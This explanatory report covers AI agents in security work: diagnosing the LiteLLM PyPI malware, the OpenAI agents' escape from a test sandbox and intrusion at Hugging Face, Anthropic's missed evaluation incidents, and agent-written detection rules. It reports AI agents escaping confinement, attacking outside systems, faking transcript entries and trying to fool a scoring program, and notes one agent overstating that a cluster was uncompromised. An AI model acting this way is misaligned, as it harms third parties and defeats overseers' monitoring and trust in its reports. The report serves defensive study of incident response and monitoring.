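Python reads files ending in `.pth` from its package folder every time it starts, and runs any line in them that begins with `import`. The attackers put one such line in `litellm_init.pth`, so any Python program that started in that environment ran the malware, even if it never used LiteLLM.

The line started a second Python process to decode and run the rest of the malware. That process read the same `.pth` file as it started, so it launched another, and so on until the laptop ran out of resources. Programmers call this a fork bomb, and here it was a mistake. McMahon notes that the `-S` option would have prevented it by making the new process skip `.pth` files.

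Without the bug, the malware would have been much harder to notice. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys (files that let a user log in to other machines), encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* estimates that it could have run unnoticed for days or weeks. dot_treo, the other person known to have found it at about the same time, also began investigating after a laptop ran out of memory (*Tell HN*). So the case is weak evidence that a coding agent would help against quieter malware, since someone first has to suspect the machine.

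### A fresh copy in a container

The agent's new explanation could also have been wrong, and this time McMahon asked for confirmation. Over the next 18 minutes, the agent found that the package's list of contents included the malicious file, so the file had come with the package. It found no matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page. It also printed the malware's code, which is safe because reading a text file doesn't execute it.

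McMahon then asked the agent to download the package again inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and warned it not to run the malware by accident. A Python package is usually a zip archive, so the agent could look inside without installing it. It found `litellm_init.pth`, a 34,628-byte file that started with the same code.

This ruled out something on the laptop having added the file. It also showed that PyPI was still distributing the malware at 11:58. McMahon later wrote that Claude had reproduced "the entire malware trigger" in the container, but the transcript shows only a download and an inspection. That was enough for a report to PyPI, and it was safer than reproducing the crash, which would have meant running malware that steals credentials. The evidence linking the file to the crash is the matching base64 text and the code, which plainly starts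 copies of itself.

By McMahon's account, the check took about two minutes, compared with the 27 minutes spent on harmless explanations. It still carried some risk, because the agent could have failed to follow his warning. The commenter qezz argues that a person should do this step by hand, since downloading a package in a container takes only a command or two. That seems right for anyone who knows the commands, but McMahon was using the agent partly so that he didn't have to remember them. For someone in his position, the container is the important protection, provided it can't access the user's own files and passwords.

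### Deleted evidence and a second infection

When McMahon asked the agent whether it had found the file, it said yes and added that it had deleted both cached copies. Deleting them was sensible containment, but the agent should first have saved a copy in a form that Python wouldn't run. The contents survived in the agent's saved output, and PyPI still had the package. If the attackers or PyPI had already withdrawn the release, that output might have been McMahon's only copy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tells affected users to remove the file immediately, and to preserve relevant artefacts if a security team is investigating.

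The agent's list of urgent actions covered replacing passwords and keys, clearing the cache and reporting the package. It didn't include disconnecting the laptop or disabling the plugin that had installed the malware, though an earlier reply had suggested removing the plugin for the wrong reason. Later that day McMahon opened a file, which launched Cursor and triggered the malicious package again. The laptop began to freeze and he had to force another restart. Any new password he had stored on it in the meantime would have been exposed too. The commenter barnas2, who works in security, says McMahon should have quarantined the machine and called his security staff as soon as he suspected malware.

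The agent was also too sure about the damage. It checked the company's Kubernetes cluster, the group of servers that runs its software, for the programs this malware installs. It found none and wrote that the cluster "was not compromised". But the malware had probably read the credentials for that cluster, and someone using them to copy data wouldn't need to install anything. The agent did recommend replacing the credentials.

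### Why a first explanation is hard to dislodge

An agent's earlier replies stay in the text the model uses to choose its next step. Once that text included the explanation "a Claude Code session stuck in a loop", Claude Code's logs were the obvious place to look. Without it, an investigator might have started with software installed on the laptop shortly before the crash. *ProvAgent* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for investigating attacks, warns that a single agent's early mistakes can bias its later steps in this way.

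The problem also appears when software fails for ordinary reasons. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 48,000 simulated failures in cloud systems. Their list of 16 common reasoning errors includes anchoring, where a model commits to one hypothesis too early.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) measured whether models stop investigating at the right time. The models were given real case files on accidents and vehicle defects. They had to request the evidence piece by piece, then either state a cause or leave the case open. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but in 91% it presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It stated a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined.

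The researchers then removed the evidence that supported the correct conclusion. The share of cases that Gemini closed was only 7 percentage points lower than when they removed the same amount of other evidence, so its decision to stop depended little on whether it had the evidence it needed. The cases weren't security incidents, but McMahon's agent behaved similarly when it offered two different causes for the crash without a log entry showing either.

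Training can make models more careful, but also too reluctant to close cases. After Bi and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good investigations, the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%, but the model closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. A responder with an intruder on the network may not be able to wait for an agent that leaves most solvable cases open.

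McMahon advises that when Claude says everything is fine, "maybe ask it twice". His transcript suggests that this isn't enough, because the agent's second explanation was just as wrong as its first and more confident. In ALERT-BENCH, too, reviewing a verdict often made it worse. It would be better to ask the agent for evidence that could disprove the harmless explanation, such as the log of the supposed runaway session. If the log doesn't exist, the explanation is less credible.

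### When non-specialists raise the alarm

After the container check, McMahon emailed PyPI and the LiteLLM maintainers. The agent had suggested PyPI's security address, but he wrote the emails himself. By 12:02 he had also published a warning that the agent had drafted.

Published accounts disagree about how long the malware stayed available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. Both times must be too short, because the first malicious version, 1.82.7, was uploaded at 10:39 and McMahon's container downloaded the package 79 minutes later. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. It says the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, which matches the time of McMahon's email if PyPI counted from 10:39.

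At PyPI's average of roughly 780 downloads a minute, the package would have been downloaded about 21,000 times in the 27 minutes before the agent identified the malware. A faster diagnosis might not have prevented all of those downloads, since PyPI took 72 minutes after the first report to quarantine the package.

Automated scanners can be faster than any of this. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's tools detected and blocked the malicious versions within seconds. But the package stayed on PyPI, so people without such tools kept installing it. PyPI says 13 user reports sped up its response. When attackers compromised another package, telnyx, reports from trusted contributors triggered an automatic quarantine, but this response took longer, coming 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report.

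The problem was also harder to suppress because several people reported it in different places. At 12:44, according to Snyk, the attackers posted 88 bot comments in 102 seconds on the GitHub page where users were discussing the malware. They then used a maintainer's stolen account to close the discussion.

On Hacker News, McMahon asked whether security people saw reports like his as a benefit or a headache. lq9AJ8yrfs, who has managed vulnerability reports for large companies, replied that most of the trouble comes from people who send in anything resembling a vulnerability and ask for money, but that McMahon's report was good and they would have fast-tracked one like it. Another commenter suggested having language models sort the reports, but joatmon-snoo replied that people using such models can produce enough spam to overwhelm any such filter. PyPI requires reporters to log in before using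 its malware button, which deters some honest people but also makes mass reporting harder.

The objection about volume is serious, and McMahon's success doesn't answer it, because engineers have little reason to publish a transcript in which an agent led them to blame a harmless package, or one in which they accepted "not malware" and went back to work. His report was useful because PyPI's staff could check it quickly. It named a version and a file, so anyone could download the package and look. Asking non-specialists to do the same check before they report would remove many false alarms, and in this case it would have taken about two minutes.

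## Searching large bodies of logs with agents

McMahon's investigation covered one laptop, but an intruder who gets into a company's servers can leave traces on hundreds of machines, far more than people can read during the attack. Agents can get through that much text in hours. However, if they don't receive some of the evidence, the timeline they write will read as smoothly as a complete one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

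In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents in an environment that should have had no open internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents escaped through a flaw in an internal package server and used login credentials they found online to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. They had inferred that it might host material that would help them pass the test. They published malicious datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to leak secrets and then run commands. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

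AI detected an intrusion at Hugging Face before people did, but the warning didn't reach them promptly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model triages the company's security signals and that a combination of those signals flagged the attack. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the AI connected the signals correctly but the system rated them too low to page the engineer on call. Another summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says that nothing connected the signals during the attack. Both summaries attribute the delayed response to the severity rating.

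ZenML doesn't say how long the delay was, but it was less than about two and a half days, because the agents got in on Saturday 11 July and their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. Even a few hours mattered, because the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Triage accuracy figures usually leave out this kind of failure, in which a triage agent recognises an attack but files it as routine, giving the attacker as much time as if the agent had dismissed it.

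### From raw logs to a timeline

After people had contained the intrusion, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The company estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. That estimate probably describes a first pass, since the detailed timeline came out two weeks after the attack ended. This kind of analysis has several steps, and each can lose or distort evidence.

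A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a program cuts a large log into pieces, by hour or by machine for example, and gives each piece to a separate agent. Another agent merges the findings. The cuts can hide connections between events. If the log is cut by hour and an intruder steals a password at 10:58 and uses it at 11:03, one agent sees the theft and another sees what looks like an ordinary login. A whole piece can also go unreported if its agent crashes or stops early, which is easy to miss because the merged report is only a little shorter.

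Three outside researchers had a similar problem when they studied the same attack using OpenAI's records of its agents' actions and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that one of their analysis agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and that they didn't notice for some time.

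The next step is decoding. The attacking agents split their data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that combines each byte with a byte from a secret key and is reversed by applying the same key again. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually found. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the key, which had leaked into the logs. It deciphered most but not all of the attackers' material, so the plain search may have found less than 25% of everything stolen. An agent that searched the scrambled logs for passwords would have got mostly empty results, which agents tend to take as a sign that nothing is wrong. Decoding is easy to check because the wrong key produces gibberish.

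Clustering groups similar or related actions so an analyst can read one example instead of dozens. Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, reports 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so the log contained a lot of repetition. But a successful attempt can look almost the same as the failures around it. Suppose an agent tries 200 keys on a storage account and the 143rd works. Summarizing that cluster as "failed attempts to open storage" would be accurate for 199 of the 200 attempts but would omit the breach.

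To build a timeline, the agents put events from different systems in order. System clocks differ, some logs use local time, and some records have no times. An error of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect, for example by making a stolen password appear to have been used before the theft. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues worked from gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but none for individual actions. They estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve.

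The agents also extract indicators of compromise, which other systems can then search for. These were of little use for blocking here, since the attackers worked through public services such as paste sites and more than a hundred single-use web addresses. Blocking the sites would also have affected ordinary users, and blocking an address after its single use would have been too late. But by comparing lists of indicators, OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an online storage account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

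A list of compromised credentials has to include every credential the intruder could read, not just those the logs show being used. Even that list can be incomplete. The agents found a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to create login tokens, and they used it to make valid tokens of their own, which no list of stolen tokens would include. According to ZenML, Hugging Face replaced all its tokens and credentials, including those for clusters that the agents hadn't directly accessed. This takes a lot of effort, but it works even if the list is incomplete.

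The last job is to separate real damage from failed attempts and decoys. A log entry for a command doesn't prove that the command worked. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face engineers who wrote the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive cloud command the attackers sent had the option `DryRun=True`, which makes the system simulate an action without carrying it out. An agent that overlooked this option could report that servers had been deleted when they were still running.

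Hugging Face matched the attackers' commands with records from its own platform, which was the right approach because relying on an attacker's logs alone is risky. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the OpenAI agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more careful attacker could use the same method to mislead investigators.

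### What later accounts added and corrected

The first notice described "the full attacker action log". Hugging Face published the detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers only the roughly 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". Most of the evidence came from a hacked server outside Hugging Face that the attackers had used as a base. The security team retrieved some of that server's logs while stopping the intrusion.

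When Hugging Face published the notice in July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack and was still checking whether the attackers had reached customer data. By the time it published the timeline later that month, it knew that the models were OpenAI's and that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, which seemed to contain test problems and solutions.

Hugging Face's reconstruction treats the attacker as one agent and starts on 9 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages to each other in OpenAI's records, found that about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI dates the first relevant activity to 8 July. The 17,600 attempts in the recovered log average only about 25 per agent. Some agents may have contributed only advice, but the log is probably incomplete.

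Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. Hugging Face's inference was sensible, since the attackers did take solutions, but an attacker's commands are weak evidence of motive.

Some reassuring findings also need careful reading. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches in its code repositories. Yet OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposed change to the code) and triggered an automated workflow. The change never reached production, and the branch no longer exists. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face reviewed only what remained in the repositories afterwards. Dubach similarly notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging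 Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data was stolen.

### When commercial models refuse

Before using GLM-5.2, which did most of this analysis, Hugging Face sent its logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) lists malware analysis and incident-response analysis among the blocked tasks. The models that refused included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

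GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face did so, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its own systems. The Chinese news agency Xinhua presented the model as helping to resolve the crisis, but EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) points out that Hugging Face's security team had already contained the intrusion. The refusals therefore affected the investigation, not the containment. They would have been a bigger problem for a company that needed the analysis to locate the intruder.

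Hugging Face advises choosing a capable model that runs on your own hardware and testing it before an incident. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on the company's blog four days after the notice, turns this advice into a practical guide. Hugging Face has a commercial interest because its business is distributing open-weight models, but the advice is still good. The company also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

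Providers block this material because an attacker would send much the same thing. Someone who wants to improve an exploit can paste it in and ask what it does, just as a responder would, and can also claim to be a responder. The filters do seem to stop attacks. Anthropic tested the ones it ships with Claude Fable 5 on three incidents in which its own models had broken into real companies' systems, and found that they would have blocked all three. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the steps in the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI hadn't switched them off for the test.

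The two sides disagree less than it might seem, since hardly anyone in this dispute wants the filters removed for everybody. Providers lack a way to recognise a genuine responder quickly enough. Wijk and colleagues also ran into OpenAI's filters when they began their investigation. OpenAI then let them use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, with the filters off, which they call "crucial for our work". But OpenAI had invited them in and knew who they were. A company that finds an intruder on a Saturday night can't prove its identity in time to a provider that doesn't know it, so any exemption has to be in place beforehand.

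An exemption also wouldn't remove the risk of sending an outside company logs full of working passwords, so even a team that has one may find it worth running a model on its own hardware. The team should first test the model on an old incident with known answers, because a model that accepts attack logs may still analyse them badly.

Cost is a fair objection. A commenter under Hugging Face's notice asked whether a small organisation could get by with a much smaller model, since most victims don't have Hugging Face's spare hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four desktop AI computers and "does not cost a fortune". Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how well a smaller model would perform.

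### How Anthropic missed an incident

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic had been running security exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access in some exercises.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that the review covered 141,006 evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". That figure counts only the runs that met this condition, not all evaluation runs.

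Anthropic's July report did not include every incident. In a later report, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an evaluation organisation that was going to investigate the incidents independently. When Anthropic scanned the missing set, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The earliest incidents in the July report were from April.

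The mistake was apparently in choosing which transcripts to read. A more capable model reading the same 141,006 transcripts wouldn't have found the fourth incident, because it wasn't in them.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search:

| | First search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 141,000 | About 481 million |
| What it covered | Cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | All transcripts from its security research team, plus many other evaluations, training environments and logs from subagents |
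| Method | Agentic search | A scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged |
| Incidents | 3 | The same 3 and the fourth, with no others as serious |

The main change was that the wider search relied less on judgement about where the problem might be. Its first stage checked every transcript for simple signs, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This is crude, but it doesn't require knowing which exercises had the wrong settings. Claude then had to read only about 2% of the transcripts.

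The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but the test was small. All four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it designed the search. The first stage could also miss an address that a model had encoded, as the agents at Hugging Face did with much of their traffic. Checking a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the scan didn't flag would help show how often that happens.

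A separate Anthropic experiment revealed a weakness in the second stage. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the harm wasn't real. Claude did flag the incident in the wider search, but it might miss another one for the same reason.

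Anthropic was probably not wrong to hurry. The two victims it could reach at first hadn't noticed the break-ins, and they heard about them four days after the review began. Waiting for a complete search would have left them exposed for weeks. Anthropic also wrote that its report reflected its current understanding and might change. The report would have been better if it had explained how Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs and how many others it hadn't searched. Anyone affected by the fourth incident had to wait until at least August to hear about it.

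### Checking what a search missed

If a server's logs never arrived, a timeline built from the logs has no entry for that server. Reading the timeline more carefully won't reveal the gap, so checking whether it is complete requires information from outside the search.

The easiest way to check that the agents covered all the logs is to compare their record count with a known total. If the SIEM holds 2,400,000 records for the weekend and the agents' pieces add up to 2,150,000, then 250,000 records are unaccounted for. The comparison takes minutes, and ordinary code should do the counting, not the agent that did the search. A company with 310 servers can likewise compare its inventory with the list of servers in the agents' results and investigate each one that's missing.

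gentic.news' *Anthropic*, an AI-generated news summary and so a weak source, describes a biology test with a known answer in which Claude Sonnet 4 returned between 5 and 106 of the 266 Ebola virus sequences it had to retrieve. The missing sequences moved the estimated origin of the outbreak from 2014 to 1922. Someone who didn't know the correct total would have seen only a list of sequences and a date, with no sign that the list was incomplete.

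Often nobody knows the total, but investigators can estimate coverage using a random sample from an independent source. Wijk and colleagues did this well. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. Such a search finds the agents that did what the investigators expected. After the researchers raised the question of completeness, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by the simpler test of whether the agent had used the hidden message board through which the attackers coordinated. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, and the first set contained less than a quarter of them.

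The researchers then drew 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many of the transcripts had gaps, though, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

A sample of this kind tests whether the search looked in the right places, and it is good at finding large gaps. If a search has missed a fraction m of the records, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one missed record is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. A sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance of including a missed record if the search missed 2% of the records, but only a 26% chance if it missed one in 1,000. Sampling is not a practical way to find the incidents themselves. Anthropic's four incidents involved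 seven of 481 million runs, and a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly include none of them.

Another method is to compare two separate searches. Suppose one agent finds 40 compromised accounts, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second agent found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it does equally well on all compromised accounts, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50. Together the agents found 46, so about four are probably still missing.

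This works only if the agents make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. In ALERT-BENCH, five approaches using one model all dismissed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have dismissed only about nine of the same alerts. Two copies of the same agent will therefore tend to overlap too much in what they find, and the estimate of what's missing will be too low. A second search should use a different method, such as a plain text search alongside an agent, or start from different logs.

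None of these checks can recover evidence that the attacker deleted before anyone made a copy. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents had changed much there, but they couldn't rule it out.

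## Writing detection rules from threat reports and exploit code

Once investigators understand an attack, a SOC can write a detection rule to catch the next attempt. When a security company publishes a report on a new attack, other companies want a rule for it quickly, and an agent can draft one in minutes. But if a mistake stops the rule from raising alerts, the SOC may not notice, because a correct rule doesn't raise any either when nobody is attacking.

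### From report to rule

Suppose a report describes intruders who read saved passwords with curl, a program that comes with Windows and normally downloads files. Given an address that starts with `file:///`, curl reads a file on the machine itself. An agent with access to the report and the SIEM could turn this into a rule as follows:

1. It extracts the behaviour. The report probably also lists indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' network addresses, but attackers can change those in minutes.
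2. It finds the log source. Windows can record every program that starts, in what Sigma users call the process-creation log.
3. It learns the fields. Each record has named fields, and the agent looks up which ones hold the program's path and its command line (the text of the command that started it).
4. It drafts the rule.
5. It runs the draft on recorded data.
6. It revises the draft if it matched too much or too little, and runs it again.

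The result might look like this in Sigma, a text format for detection rules that a converter can translate into the query languages of many SIEMs:

```yaml
title: Local file read with curl
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\curl.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: 'file:///'
  condition: selection
```

The rule fires only when a single record matches both lines under `selection`. It is a simplified version of a public rule that *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) used to test language models.

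The third step is easy to get wrong because every system has its own field names. The command line is `CommandLine` in Sigma, `ProcessCommandLine` in Microsoft's Defender logs, and `process.command_line` in Elastic. A model trained on all three formats can easily produce a plausible field name that doesn't exist in any of them.

### A rule that never fires

In this version the agent has made one mistake, and the rest of the rule is unchanged:

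```yaml
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\curl.exe'
    ProcessArguments|contains: 'file:///'
  condition: selection
```

Sigma's process-creation records have no field called `ProcessArguments`. A rule that uses this name still passes a syntax check, which tests only whether the file is well formed, and the converter will usually copy the name into the query unchanged. The result then depends on the SIEM. Microsoft's query engine, Kusto, rejects a query that names an unknown column, so the author finds out about the error. Splunk treats the missing field as empty, so the search runs normally and returns zero matches every time.

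Running the draft on recorded data may not expose the mistake, because if nobody has used this technique on the network, a correct rule would return nothing too. Once the broken rule is live, the SIEM lists it as active, and a manager who asks whether the company can detect the attack in the report will be told that it can. An analyst may also take the lack of alerts as a sign that the intruders were never on the network. Triage agents make the same mistake when they dismiss an alert after an empty search, but that affects only one alert, while a broken rule can stay in place for years.

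A field can also exist but be empty. Windows leaves command lines out of its own process-creation log unless an administrator turns on a setting. If a company never turned it on and has no other source of command lines, even the correct rule would produce no alerts.

### A rule that floods the queue

Davaslioglu and Kompella gave the same task to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It kept the command-line condition and dropped the one about curl:

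```yaml
detection:
  selection_cli:
    CommandLine|contains: 'file:///'
  condition: all of selection_*
```

This rule fires whenever any program starts with such an address on its command line, and Windows can start the browser that way to open a saved web page or PDF. If one in five of a company's 2,000 employees opens one such file a day, the rule raises 400 alerts a day, about four times what the median SOC in Kohgadai's survey receives from all its rules combined.

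The rule got full marks for syntax and field names. Only the judge, a language model that compared it with the original rule, marked it down, giving it 4 out of 10 for selectivity. The rule would catch the attack, but it would also raise hundreds of false alerts. Somebody would probably switch it off within a week, and it would then detect nothing, like the rule with the invented field.

### Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark

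Many tests of AI-written detection rules check only the rules' text. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents do the whole job of turning threat reports into detection queries, which are then run on real logs. Working from 37 public reports and detection references, the researchers carried out attacks on three platforms: Linux machines, Azure Kubernetes Service (Microsoft's service for running software in containers) and the wider Azure cloud. They recorded one to three days of logs from each source, including the attacks and ordinary activity.

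The main test has 50 tasks. The agent receives a description of what to detect, and it can search the reports, look up the fields in each log table and run queries. It then submits a Sigma rule and a query in KQL, Microsoft's query language. The score combines these parts:

| What the benchmark scores | Weight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant threat reports | 12.5% | A model judges relevance and reasoning |
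| Naming the attack techniques | 7.5% | Overlap with the correct list |
| Finding the right log tables | 10% | Overlap with the correct list |
| Running at least two successful queries | 5% | Yes or no |
| The final rules | 65% | F1 score for the KQL query's results; a model judges the Sigma rule |

Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting the same model at different levels of reasoning effort separately. Six of them show the pattern:

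| Model | Total score (0 to 1) | Share of the final-rule points | Tasks with two or more successful queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 57% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 52% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 0.572 | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.541 | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 35% | 2% |

The best model earned little more than half the points for the rules themselves. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

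The total score is a poor guide for choosing a model, because 35% of it depends on the steps a model takes rather than the rules it writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third overall but wrote slightly worse rules than GPT-5 at low effort, which seldom ran a second successful query. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that medium reasoning effort beat high effort in all three GPT-5 versions, and suggest that the models overthink. Each gap between medium and high effort is smaller than the standard error, so this could easily be chance.

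The average scores across all models were 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 in the cloud. Many of the Linux attacks consist of a single command that leaves one type of record. The cloud attacks take several steps, and a rule has to connect sign-in records with records of administrative changes. But all eight cloud tasks are rated hard, so the lower cloud scores could reflect a harder platform, harder attacks, or both.

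In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a rule to detect a simple Linux trick, in which an intruder passes a command to the scheduling program `at` so that it runs later. The model found a report on the technique, looked up the fields, ran several queries and saw the attack in the logs. It earned 96% of the points for these intermediate steps but only 41% for the final rules. The detection query had an F1 score of 0.35, probably in part because one of its conditions matches every use of `at`, including legitimate ones.

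The Sigma version has a different problem. The rule printed in the paper uses a modifier called `any`, which isn't part of the Sigma format, so a converter should reject it. (The paper abbreviates the rule, which may have introduced the error.) In its last step, the agent validated only the JSON file that contained its answer. The benchmark never runs the Sigma rules. A model reads and scores them, and it gave this one 0.61 out of 1.

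CTI-REALM makes rule writing easier in two ways. Its logs always contain the attack, so an agent can fit the rule to it, whereas a SOC writing a rule from a report may have no example in its own logs. The task descriptions also reveal much of the behaviour to look for, such as shell commands piped to `at`.

This may explain what happened when the researchers withheld the threat reports from the top five models. Total scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, but much of that drop was automatic, since the agents could no longer earn points for finding reports. The final rules' quality score fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reports are essential for good rules, but such a small drop in quality suggests a modest benefit. CTI-REALM is therefore better evidence of how well agents find fields and write queries than of how well they read reports.

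### Attempts to prevent invented fields

The obvious precaution is to make the agent look up the fields before it writes anything. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini human-written notes that told it never to guess table names and always to check column names first. If a query returned nothing, the model was to recheck the names, loosen the text match and remove the time limits. With the notes, its total score rose from 0.371 to 0.432.

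An agent that follows that advice and loosens a rule's conditions until something matches can turn a rule that returns nothing into one that floods the queue with alerts. The agent should check the names first, and loosen the conditions only if it knows that the logs contain the attack.

**Templates.** *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour et al., 2026) describes AutoSigma, which starts from existing human-written rules. It splits a threat report into single attack steps and searches SigmaHQ, a public collection of more than 3,600 rules, for the ones closest in meaning to each step. A model then adapts the closest rule. A new rule adapted from an existing one about curl, for example, should inherit the correct `CommandLine` field. A second model scores the draft and returns it with comments, for at most five rounds.

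On five reports about the Chinese hacking group APT41, AutoSigma wrote only valid rules when it used GPT-4o-mini with a second model. Without the second model, 87% of the rules were valid. When AutoSigma used a small local model, adding the second model raised the share of valid rules from 50% to 76%. With a cloud model, AutoSigma's rules included about 95% of the reports' indicators of compromise, compared with 18% for ChatGPT on its own.

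A rule is "valid" here if the standard converter, sigma-cli, can turn it into a SIEM query. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues add that a valid rule should detect at least one malicious event, but they measured whether rules converted. The `ProcessArguments` rule could therefore count as valid. They write that the second model is meant to improve quality, not to handle hallucinations. They rely instead on models with security training and a low temperature setting, which makes a model's output less random. They tested this by measuring how similar the rules were in meaning to the original report, but a rule can describe the attack perfectly and still name a field that doesn't exist.

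With the Llama model, the rules for those five reports covered 39 attack techniques that the reports didn't mention. The paper counts these as extra coverage, since AutoSigma adds background from public databases. Some may be useful, but a rule for a technique the attackers might have used needs at least as much testing as a rule for one they did use.

AutoSigma is also slow enough that its designers intend it for offline work, not for use during an attack.

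**Training.** Davaslioglu and Kompella instead trained small models on 3,635 SigmaHQ rules. The models can run on a closed network with no outside connection, such as a military one. The researchers checked each field in a generated rule against a list of the fields that its type of log normally has, and scored the result out of 10:

| Model | Syntax | Field names | Overall quality, judged by a model |
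|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 3.84 | 1.73 | 4.61 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on Sigma rules | 9.29 | 7.73 | 8.17 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.76 | 7.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.64 | 1.07 | 5.28 |

Gemma's results quantify the silent-rule problem. Most of its output was well formed, but hardly any of the field names matched the log. Training fixed much of this for Mistral, but its field-name score of 7.73 was still more than a fifth below the maximum.

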